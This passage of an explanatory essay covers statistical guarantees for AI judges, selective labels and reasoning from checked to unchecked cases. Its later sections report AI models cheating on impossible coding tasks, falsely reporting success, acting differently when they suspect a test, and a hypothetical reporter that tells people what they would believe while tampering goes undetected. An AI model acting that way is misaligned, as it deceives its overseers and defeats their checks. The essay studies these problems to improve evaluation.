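If f(x) is the judge's verdict on case x, c(x) its confidence and λ the chosen threshold, the guarantee is that

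P( f(x) = human label | c(x) ≥ λ ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the labelled sample. The first probability is about a new case that the judge accepts. The second allows for an unlucky sample. With δ = 0.1, up to one sample in ten can lead to a threshold that misses the target, and the user has no way of telling from the sample that this has happened.

Refused cases go to a stronger judge. Jung and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, then used GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4. They set each judge's threshold using only the labelled cases that the earlier judges had refused, and gave each judge a third of δ. The chain's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it meets the target if each of theirs does. If GPT-4 also refuses, the case gets no verdict.

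They tested the chain on summaries (TL;DR), real conversations with chatbots (ChatArena) and a benchmark designed for testing judges (Auto-J). For each dataset, they split the labelled cases at random 1,000 times, using one part to set the thresholds and the other to test them, with δ = 0.1:

| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that met the target | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
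| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time on ChatArena and 63% on Auto-J. Without the upper bound, the threshold was the lowest one at which GPT-4's error rate in the sample was below the target, and GPT-4 then met the target on TL;DR in only 47.5% of splits. All three judges are far weaker than the best models of 2026, which could probably accept more cases, but the guarantee has the same form for any judge.

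### Extensions from 2026

Jung and colleagues assume that the error rate tends to rise as the confidence threshold falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found exceptions with GPT-4 as the judge, where agreement with people sometimes fell as confidence rose. They trained a small network to rank cases by how likely people were to agree with the verdict, and this ranking met the target agreement more often.

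Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, argue that the problem gets worse when a judge must pick the best of many answers, because it has to spread its probability over all of them. They first use labelled cases to find a shortlist size that includes the human favourite at least 90% of the time. The judge then picks from the shortlist only when it is confident enough to be right at least 90% of the time, for an overall target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With ten answers, the shortlist method met this target in over 90% of splits, while the single-threshold method met it in only 48–79%.

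Those failures are hard to explain by poor ranking alone. The argument for fixed-sequence testing doesn't depend on the shape of the risk–coverage curve, so a poor ranking should make the search stop early and accept fewer cases, but the guarantee should still hold. Some of the reported figures also contradict each other. For one judge, agreement averaged 74% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet it supposedly reached 81% in 48% of the splits. With that average and spread, agreement could have reached 81% in at most about 13% of the splits. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how often the simpler method fails.

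A judge may also favour whichever answer it sees first. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asks the judge about each pair in both orders and averages the results. With a target error rate of 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many cases as simpler methods did.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), by the same three researchers, moves from human preferences to facts. Its judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still too low, it abstains. On one set of questions, searching raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's coverage from 7% to 82% with a 20% limit on errors. Stricter limits were much harder to meet. When the judges assessed a stronger model's answers to the same questions, none could accept more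 than 1% of cases with a 5% limit.

The proof in that paper covers a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, one for each attempt. In practice, the method searches many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most cases, which again raises the chance that the chosen pair qualified by luck. The average error rate stayed within the target in every experiment, but it could do so even if many individual splits exceeded the target. The paper also reports a version that corrects for the search by dividing δ by the number of pairs.

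### New cases from a different population

The guarantee is an average over accepted cases from the population that supplied the labelled sample. Like the averages in online learning, it can hide a high error rate in a rare type of case.

Thresholds sometimes still work after the population changes. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from a different group. The judges still met each target in more than 90% of splits, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, when many of the top results had changed, and the old thresholds still kept errors within the limit. Both changes were mild, since the second group of chatbots answered similar questions and the repeated searches used the same questions.

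Other changes can invalidate the thresholds even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes models that answered alone during calibration but later saw other models' answers before giving their own. Seeing those answers can change how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy, so the original guarantee no longer applies.

Delay can create a similar mismatch. If the analyst from the ten-question example sets a confidence threshold using only resolved questions, nearly all of those questions will be short-range. Applying the threshold to five-year questions requires a bridging assumption that errors are no more common among accepted long-range predictions than among accepted short-range ones.

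The guarantee also doesn't limit errors among refused cases. In the table, the judge would be wrong in 31% of the cases it refused at the 85% threshold, but the guarantee for accepted cases would hold whatever that rate was.

### Agreement with people is not the same as truth

Jung and colleagues count a judge as wrong when it disagrees with the human label. In one of their published examples, the question is who Nikola Tesla was. The first answer describes Tesla only as a great electrical engineer. The second is much longer, but it calls Tesla a woman and credits Tesla with discovering alternating current. All the annotators preferred the second answer, and so did the judge, so its choice counts as correct.

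How well agreement with people measures a judge's accuracy depends on how often the people are right. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and a judge agrees with the human labels in 90% of accepted cases. The judge's accuracy on those accepted cases is then within 10 percentage points of the labels' accuracy. If the labels are 98% accurate, the judge is right at least 88% of the time. If people are guessing and are right half the time, the judge's accuracy is between 40% and 60%, however high its confidence.

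Reference answers can replace human preferences when someone already knows the truth, as with the factual questions Badshah and colleagues used. But in their main results, a small language model labeled whether each answer matched the reference, so the guarantee is about agreement with that model's labels. Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than judging it without one, so these labels are probably more accurate, but they can still be wrong.

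*CS-WCP* (2026), which deals with changes in the mix of cases a judge sees, similarly says that guarantees for sets of verdicts don't show that the judge is accurate or unbiased. When people can't answer a type of question reliably, a larger labelled sample gives more certainty that the judge agrees with them, but not that its verdicts are correct.

### Using refusals to direct checks

One reply is that refusals are useful because they show which cases to check when checks are limited. At the 85% threshold in the table, the judge refuses 500 cases, 155 of which it would have got wrong. If experts can check 500 cases and always find the right answer, checking the refused ones leaves 25 errors in the whole set of 1,000, compared with about 90 if they check 500 at random. Geifman and El-Yaniv had this use in mind for medicine, where human experts would handle the refused cases.

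The benefit is smaller when the experts are also unsure. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each of 600 ChatArena cases. On average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on cases the judges accepted, compared with 82% on cases they refused. One more human opinion is therefore less likely to settle a refused case. If the answer won't be known for years, a refusal can only serve as a warning not to rely on a verdict.

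A stronger model can judge some of these cases, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models check each other's solutions to problems with known answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family. Checking worked best between models from different families, so it may help to send refused cases to a model from a different developer.

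Refusing uncertain cases also fails to catch the errors that a model makes with high confidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) looks for these errors by measuring how unlikely the first model's answer is according to a second model. On a broad multiple-choice test, this score was higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for a score based on the first model's own uncertainty. Guessing would give 50%, so the method still misses many confident errors.

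Some checks should go to accepted cases, even though most of them are right, because otherwise nobody would notice if they got worse. If their error rate had risen from 5% to 20%, checking 50 of them at random would turn up about ten errors instead of two or three. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) shows how a system can adjust its thresholds as the true answers come in, including when they arrive late or only for the cases it selected.

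## Cases checked at random and cases checked by type

How much a set of checks reveals about the unchecked cases depends on how the checked cases were chosen. If they were chosen at random, the results apply to all the cases within a known margin of error. If they were all of one type, such as the easiest to check, the same number of checks may reveal nothing about the other cases.

### The range that unchecked cases leave open

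Suppose someone checks a share q of the cases and finds an error rate of e among them. In the unchecked share, 1 − q, anything from none to all of the answers could be wrong. So

q·e ≤ overall error rate ≤ q·e + (1 − q)

The economist Charles Manski has developed worst-case bounds of this kind since the late 1980s. For the judge that accepted 500 of 1,000 cases at a confidence threshold of 85% and got 5% of those wrong, the bounds on the overall error rate would have been 2.5% and 52.5% if people had labelled only the accepted cases. The actual rate was 18%. If people had instead labelled a random 500 of the 1,000 cases, the error rate in the sample would have been within about 2.4 points of 18% in 95% of draws.

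The width of the range is 1 − q, so more data doesn't narrow it unless the checked share grows. Labelling 500,000 accepted cases out of a million would still leave a range of 50 points. A bridging assumption can also narrow the range. If we assumed that refused cases were at most five times as likely to be wrong as accepted ones, the upper limit would fall from 52.5% to 15%. But that assumption is false here, because the judge would have got 31% of the refused cases wrong.

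### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, and roughly 325 of them had Lean code. Suppose all 325 are correct.

If OpenAI had picked these 325 manuscripts at random, we could infer a lot about the other 397. Suppose five of the 722 were wrong. A random draw of 325 would have just under a 5% chance of missing all five. So we could say with 95% confidence that at most four of the other 397, or about 1%, are wrong. This holds even if errors cluster because one paper uses another's result, since the calculation relies only on the draw being random.

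If the 325 are instead the manuscripts of a type that is easy to formalize, all of the other 397 could be wrong, so the error rate of the whole collection could be anything from 0% to 55%.

The available evidence suggests selection by type. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the release, promises more formalizations "as we obtain them" but gives no rule for which papers came first. According to Xena, OpenAI seems to have published before some of the formalizations were complete. If so, the papers with code would mostly be those that took the least time to formalize.

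That time depends partly on the subject. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the Lean statement of this theorem takes only nine lines, because Lean's main mathematics library already defines the function. But the library lacks some concepts needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to Xena, a recent attempt just to state it in Lean relies on more than 10,000 additional lines.

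Whether a paper is correct also affects whether it gets formalized. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so a paper whose argument can't be repaired stays in the unformalized group. Even if OpenAI had tried to formalize all 722 papers, a perfect record among the successes would show only that the check works, not how often the model makes mistakes.

OpenAI withdrew three papers on October 7. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. At least one was about Weil classes, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, so gaps in Lean's library may partly explain the missing code.

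The withdrawals alone are weak evidence about how OpenAI chose the papers. A random choice of 325 papers would have left out all three withdrawn papers about 17% of the time, and because the three share one error, they are hardly separate observations. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

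Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, and they describe such repairs as normal in advanced mathematics. Whether these count as errors depends on whether one is judging the theorem or the written argument, since a theorem can be true, and its Lean proof valid, even though the written argument has a gap.

Some of the formalized papers also belong in the unchecked group. Xena reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. If the same proportion applies to the 325 papers, only about 282 have a checked main theorem. This would raise the bound on the unchecked papers from about 1% to 1.4% if the sample was random, and the upper limit for the whole collection from 55%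 to 61% if papers were selected by type.

Selection also happened at an earlier stage. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the 722 papers it published cover 372 of them. Even a perfect check of every paper would therefore not show how often the model's attempts at the other problems looked convincing but were wrong.

A fairly small random check would settle much more than the Lean code does. Suppose experts picked 60 papers at random from the 394 unformalized ones that OpenAI hasn't withdrawn, and found all 60 correct. They could then say with 95% confidence that the error rate among the 394 was below about 5%. The 325 formalized papers can't be used to set any such limit.

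### Weighting each check by its probability

An auditor who checks cases at random can still check some types more often than others, and correct for this afterwards with inverse probability weighting. Each audited case stands for 1/π cases like itself, where π is the probability it had of being audited.

Suppose there are 1,000 hard cases and the auditor checks each with probability 0.05, independently of the others. This leads to about 50 audits, which turn up two errors. Each error counts as 1/0.05 = 20, so the estimate is 40 errors in 1,000 cases, or 4%. In general,

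estimated error rate = (1/N) · Σ Lᵢ/πᵢ

where N is the number of cases, Lᵢ is 1 if case i is wrong and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the audited cases. An error in case i adds 1/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ, so it adds exactly 1 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average, whatever the pattern of errors. Survey statisticians know this as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a paper from 1952.

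If we add 1,000 easy cases, each with an audit probability of 0.5, about 500 of them will be audited. Suppose those audits find five errors. The unweighted error rate is then seven errors in 550 checks, or 1.3%. The weighted estimate is 5 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 50 errors in 2,000 cases, or 2.5%. The unweighted rate is too low because easy cases make up most of the audits but only half of the cases.

An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. If the auditor finds two errors among the hard cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 12.3%, allowing a 5% chance of being misled at each end. More audits would narrow this range, unlike the worst-case range for cases selected by type.

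### When the chance of a check is zero

Inverse probability weighting requires positivity, which means that every case must have a known, non-zero chance of being checked. If any case has zero chance, the estimator is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

No formula can correct for cases that are never checked. If the auditor never checks 200 of the 1,000 hard cases, the audits have the same possible results, with the same probabilities, whether those 200 are all right or all wrong. Any estimate computed from the audits therefore has the same average either way, although the true error rates differ by 20 percentage points. The auditor can still estimate the error rate of the other 800 cases, but the rate for the 200 could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the estimate for the 800 is 4%, the overall rate is between 3.2% and 23.2%, even before allowing for sampling error.

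Very small audit probabilities satisfy positivity but may be of little practical use. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 cases are wrong and each case has a 0.1% chance of an audit. About 96% of the time, the auditor finds no errors and estimates an error rate of 0%. The rest of the time, the estimate is at least 100%, because each error found counts as 1,000. Over many repetitions, the estimates average 4%, the true error rate, but no single estimate is close to it.

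Selecting a case for an audit doesn't make its answer available. An auditor can pick one of the analyst's five-year questions at random, but the chance of completing the check is zero until the five years have passed. The chance is also zero for mathematical questions that nobody can settle and medical outcomes that a treatment has made unknowable. When answers take a long time to arrive, random selection can only reduce the number of cases that someone has to follow.

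### Following only some of the pending cases

Following a case until its answer arrives can itself take substantial resources. A hospital can track only so many patients after treatment, and a company can have only so many questions waiting for human annotators. Wang and Simeone study a system with K slots for pending cases. Each case it follows occupies a slot until the answer arrives. If the system drops a case early or never gives it a slot, the answer is lost.

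The system produces sets of possible answers and adjusts their size to keep the average loss at a target α, as in the version with unlimited tracking. Always filling an empty slot with the next case would be risky, because cases whose answers arrive slowly would occupy slots the longest, and an unlucky or hostile sequence could place the hardest cases when every slot was full.

Wang and Simeone instead let chance decide. If all that is known about the delays is that none exceeds d_max, their best policy is to follow each new case with a fixed probability p, for up to d_max rounds, and otherwise to ignore it. If a loss L comes in from a case that the system followed, it changes the threshold for the size of the sets by

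η(L − α)/p

where η is the step size. The division by p is inverse probability weighting, so each observed loss also stands in for those that the system didn't follow. Some cases need no slot. If a set contains every possible answer, for example, the system already knows that it can't have left out the right one.

A higher p brings in more answers, but it also makes it more likely that all the slots are full when the system picks a new case. The bound on the gap between the expected average loss and the target reflects both effects:

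gap ≤ B/(ηT) + (K + 1)/(pT) + e^(−K·h(p·d_max/K)), with h(x) = x − 1 − ln x

Here T is the number of rounds and B the highest possible score. The second term shrinks as p rises, while the third, which limits the chance of full slots, grows. The bound requires p·d_max, the most slots that the policy would fill on average, to be no more than K. With the best choice of p, the gap is at most

B/(ηT) + (2e + 1) · (d_max/T)^(K/(K+1))

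where e is about 2.718. The next table shows this bound for a maximum delay of 100 rounds, with B = 1 and η = 0.05. The last row uses the bound for unlimited tracking.

| Slots K | Gap after 10,000 rounds | Gap after 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 points | 6.4 points |
| 3 | 21 points | 0.65 points |
| 9 | 10 points | 0.16 points |
| Unlimited | 1.2 points | 0.01 points |

Wang and Simeone show that on the order of ln(T/d_max) slots are enough to match the rate for unlimited tracking, up to a constant factor. For a million rounds, this logarithm is about 9, whereas tracking every case could take 101 slots.

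With nine slots and a million rounds, the first bound is lowest when p is about 1.4%. For more than 98% of the cases that would need a slot, the system then never learns the answer, but the guarantee still includes all their losses. It can include them because the system chooses at random which cases to ignore, so an adversary can't know in advance which errors will go unseen.

The guarantee holds on average over the system's random choices and over all rounds, so a single run can miss the target. Large weights can also make the system behave erratically. With p = 1.4%, a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, one observed miss raises the threshold by about 3.2, although no score exceeds 1. The sets then contain every possible answer for several hundred rounds, until the threshold falls again. A smaller step size avoids such jumps but increases the first term of the bound.

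The guarantee also requires that every answer would arrive within d_max rounds if the system followed the case. A second version drops cases whose answers take too long and adjusts the weights to account for them. Its gap depends on the average delay instead of the maximum, which can be a big improvement. But it assumes that the delays are independent draws from one distribution, regardless of the case. If hard cases take longer, this version would drop mostly hard cases, and easy cases would be weighted to stand in for them.

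An older method, which has one slot and always gives it to the newest case, shows this weakness more clearly. It learns only from answers that arrive immediately. If 20% do, it gives each a weight of 5. Wang and Simeone point out that this method has no guarantee when the delays are arbitrary. If only easy questions get immediate answers, hard ones have no chance of being checked, so positivity fails.

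The paper's experiments included finding tumours in medical images and answering factual questions. The average loss stayed close to the target and reached it faster with more slots. The experiments simulated delays on datasets whose answers were already known, so they test the tracking method but not whether a real hospital's delays would meet the method's conditions.

### Bail decisions and loans

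Bail decisions raise the selective labels problem, which Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named in 2017. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court.

Comparing jailed defendants with released ones who have the same age, charge and criminal record is valid only under the bridging assumption that nothing outside the records affects both the decision and the outcome. That assumption can fail because judges also see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If they jail the people who seem most dangerous, the released defendants will be safer than jailed ones with the same records.

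Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method that uses differences between judges to test an algorithm. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, so that two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 (10%) fail to return. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 63 (9%) fail to return. To compare the algorithm with the strict judge, we take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 200 that the algorithm ranks as riskiest. If 42 of the remaining 700 failed to return, the algorithm's failure-to-return rate is 6% for the same number of releases as the strict judge.

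This comparison needs no guesses about missing outcomes, because the lenient judge released everyone in the algorithm's final group. It does not cover the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed. Their outcomes are unknown, so if the court had released all 1,000, anywhere from 9% to 19% could have failed to return. The strict judge's decisions alone would leave a range of 6.3% to 36.3%. Since the two groups are similar, the narrower range applies to both, apart from sampling error.

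Banks face the same problem but can solve it more directly, by lending to a few of the applicants they would normally refuse. Suppose a bank approves a random 200 out of 10,000 such applicants and 60 of them default. It can then estimate that 30% of the whole group would default, give or take about 6 points. If each default costs $5,000, the estimate costs the bank $300,000, minus the interest from those who repay. Releasing defendants at random would be much harder for a court to justify, because it would put other people at risk.

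### Medical tests

Verification bias can make a screening test look better at finding disease than it is, because doctors often follow up a positive result with a definitive test, such as a biopsy, but seldom a negative one. Suppose the definitive test is always right, and doctors give it to every patient with a positive result and to a random tenth of the others:

| Screening result | Patients | Patients with the disease | Definitive tests | Cases found |
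|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| Negative | 800 | 20 | 80 | 2 |

The screening test detected 80 of the 100 people with the disease, so its sensitivity is 80%. But it detected 80 of the 82 people with the disease who had the definitive test, so among those patients its sensitivity appears to be 98%. It correctly cleared 780 of the 900 healthy patients, or 87%, but only 78 of the 198 healthy patients who had the definitive test, or 39%, so it looks much worse at clearing healthy people than it is.

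Weighting corrects both figures. Each patient with a negative result had a one-in-ten chance of getting the definitive test, so the two cases found among them count as 20, and the estimated sensitivity is 80/(80 + 20) = 80%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a similar correction in 1983. It works if the decision to give the definitive test depends only on the screening result and other recorded information.

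If doctors instead pick the 80 patients who look most ill, they might find ten of the 20 missed cases. The same weights would turn these ten into 100 and give a sensitivity of 80/180, or 44%. The uncorrected figure, 80/90 or 89%, would be closer to the true 80%. Weighting with the wrong probabilities can therefore give a less accurate estimate than not weighting at all.

Positivity fails if nobody with a negative result gets the definitive test. The screening test then appears to have found every case, but any number of the 800 unverified patients could have the disease, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

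### Using a model's predictions to save checks

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small number of reliable labels with a model's predictions for all the cases. It uses the labels to measure how far the predictions are off on average, then corrects for the difference:

estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (label − prediction) over the labelled cases

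Suppose a model judge reads 10,000 answers and marks 7% of them as wrong. Experts check a random 400 of these answers and find that 32 are wrong. The judge marked only 24 of the 400 as wrong, because it missed ten wrong answers and marked two correct ones as wrong. Its estimate for the sample was therefore too low by 8/400, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 7% + 2% = 9%.

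The experts' labels alone would have given an estimate of 8%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which would take roughly 900 expert labels to reach without the judge. It is more precise because the judge and the experts agree on most cases, so the difference between them varies much less than the labels do.

The judge doesn't need to be accurate or calibrated for the method to work. If it is consistently too lenient, the second average corrects for that, and if its verdicts are little better than guesses, the estimate is less precise. But the experts must choose the labelled cases at random, or with known probabilities that they can use to weight the results. The judge also mustn't have learned from those labels, because it would then look more accurate on them than on the rest.

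The method therefore makes random checks more informative without replacing them. If an AI referee assessed all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts and its mistakes were measured only on the ones with Lean proofs, the correction would reflect its mistakes on papers that were easy to formalize. The referee might miss far more errors in papers on subjects that Lean's library barely covers, and the formalized papers would not reveal this. If experts had checked 60 randomly chosen unformalized papers, the same referee could help estimate the error rate among the other unformalized papers.

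## The inference from checked cases to an unchecked one

Random checks can limit the error rate in a whole group of cases, but people often have to decide about a single answer that nobody will check in time. Suppose an engineering firm asks an AI model for 1,000 calculations, checks each within days and finds ten mistakes. The firm then asks whether a planned store for chemical waste will stay sealed for 50 years, and the model answers yes. The case for relying on that answer usually has three premises:

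1. The model errs rarely on promptly checked cases.
2. This unchecked case is like them in whatever affects error.
3. A low average error rate makes it acceptable to rely on the model here.

### What the record establishes

The firm can't infer from a theorem about the long run that the model rarely errs today, because even a million wrong answers at the start wouldn't change the limit. The firm also can't confirm a limit from a finite record, because a model that got 990 of 1,000 cases right could get every later case wrong.

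Other theorems bound calibration error (as Hart's does) or regret after a fixed number of rounds, but both can be small while mistakes are common. If the best predictor in the comparison class is wrong in 30% of a million rounds, a learner with a regret of 1,000 is wrong in 30.1% of them.

The firm has counted the mistakes in its 1,000 past calculations, so it needs a theorem only to infer the error rate in new calculations of the same kind. If the 1,000 were independent draws from the same stream of work, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate in that stream is below about 1.7%.

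Independence often fails. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that an AI system is safe, but that all share an assumption. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is one in ten billion. If each paper is wrong exactly when the shared assumption is, that chance is 10%. Similarly, the firm may learn little more from a hundred calculations that reuse one formula than from one.

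### Two models with the same record

Now suppose two models gave the same 1,000 answers, including the same ten mistakes. One uses a formula in which corrosion slows down as metal ages. The other's formula is the same for the first 20 years, but then corrosion speeds up. All the firm's checks involved parts less than 20 years old. The models give different answers for the waste store, so one of them is wrong.

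No test that uses only the checked cases can show which one. If f and g are the two models, C is the set of cases the test could check, and V is its verdict, then

if f(x) = g(x) for every x in C, then V(f) = V(g)

A more sophisticated test doesn't change this. If each check is chosen based on earlier answers, both models still give the same first answer, which leads to the same second check, and so on. If the test involves chance, both models have the same probability of passing, so when the right model has a 95% chance of passing, the wrong one does too.

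The firm could still tell the models apart by reading their formulas or by checking a part more than 20 years old. The record gives no reason to prefer either model, but that doesn't mean they are equally likely.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a similar pair that training might produce. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that it still showed a diamond after a thief had taken the real one. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to forecast the picture correctly. The researchers want a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

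People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand. Developers could train the reporter on those and hope that it would also answer honestly in more complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the most natural way to answer may be to translate what the predictor has already worked out. But they describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

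- The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the translator finds the position that contains the diamond.
- The human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The translator and the simulator are both right whenever people are right. After tampering that no person could detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. The two have the same training loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

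If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, rewarding agreement with their labels would select the simulator over the translator. Suppose they mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases. A perfect simulator copies their errors and matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 9,950.

Changing the reward may not separate the two. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, considers rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, which the simulator mostly doesn't use. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, which would make its answers vary more but not make them more honest.

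### Why the comparison with ordinary induction is incomplete

All learning from experience faces a version of this problem. In the 18th century, David Hume pointed out that past cases never logically guarantee future ones. Nelson Goodman, a 20th-century philosopher, gave an example much like the two corrosion formulas. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Until that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue, yet we expect later emeralds to be green. If we distrusted a product merely because another could pass the same tests and fail later, we could not rely on any tested product.

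This is a good answer to the claim that the twin-model argument alone shows that a model is unreliable. Christiano and colleagues don't make that claim. They want a training method that works even in the worst case, so one conceivable failure is enough reason to keep looking, but the firm needs to know how likely a failure is.

Nobody has a reason to think that unexamined emeralds differ from examined ones in a way that affects their colour, but a model's checked and unchecked answers often differ in difficulty, delay and training pressure, which are known to matter.

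Cases often go unchecked because they are hard. A proof may need concepts that Lean's library lacks, or a program may take too long to run. Difficulty can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which one model tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and another falsely reported success in 29%.

When ground truth arrives late, conditions have more time to change. The delay also removes the corrections that may have kept the error rate low on checked cases, as they do for the forecaster who balances tallies of rainy days.

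Training pressure matters most when human approval supplies the reward. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argue that training then concentrates errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers, of which reviewers notice 80. Training removes nine-tenths of the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the other 20:

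| | Noticed mistakes | Missed mistakes | Apparent error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 8% | 10% |
| After training | 8 | 20 | 0.8% | 2.8% |

The model has improved a lot, but its true error rate is now 3.5 times the apparent rate, up from 1.25 times. If training also rewards convincing mistakes, the number of mistakes reviewers miss could rise.

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents that do research on AI safety. They expect such agents to make some mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might write a test of whether another model secretly pursues its own goals, then name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose. Their argument applies less to answers that a proof checker or a later event can score, because the score then doesn't depend on whether a mistake looks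 right to a reviewer.

### Cases that look like tests

A model may also behave differently in a checked case because it recognizes the case as a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models, reports that models now often suspect they are being tested. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people catch bad behaviour by AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

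In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models they studied had lower success rates in the tests, though one might expect the reverse. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's objective changed the success rate substantially, and a correct objective moved the rate in the opposite direction from a wrong one. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated what a test was for.

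A smaller experiment found a model that did behave better when told it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and this comparison comes from a single environment.

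A model's record on checked cases can make it look better or worse than it is in use. Developers can rely less on tests by monitoring models at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. It describes limits to each method.

### Three bridging assumptions

Checking randomly selected cases weakens the twin-model argument, even without a theory of why the model errs. If a wrong model differs from the right one in 10% of all cases, the probability that 100 random checks all miss the difference is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But this reasoning requires every case to have some chance of being checked, a condition called positivity. The 50-year question fails this condition because its answer can't be obtained in time.

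A shared mechanism might also justify the inference. A pocket calculator that adds three-digit numbers correctly should also add eight-digit numbers correctly, because it repeats the same steps for each digit and an engineer can inspect the circuit. The human simulator shows why using the same method is not enough. It uses one method in every case, but that method tracks what people would believe, which differs from the truth in exactly the cases that people can't check. The firm would need evidence both that the model's method doesn't change and that it stays accurate over 50 years.

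Bowkis and colleagues discuss this assumption as a relation between a training proxy, which people can score, and the true task. In their example, the proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Both seem to require understanding how models behave, so skill at one might carry over to the other. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, a model could master the proxy without improving at the true task.

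They see two ways to find out whether the skill carries over: a theory of generalization good enough to predict it, or a better way to evaluate the true task. To develop these, they suggest experiments on completed research projects whose results are too recent for the model to know. They worry less about ordinary changes between training and use, because developers can keep training the model on new cases.

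A third assumption limits how much the mix of cases differs. Let P(x) be the share of type x among the checked cases, Q(x) its share among the unchecked ones, and e(x) the error rate for that type, which must be the same in both groups. If the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) is never more than B, then

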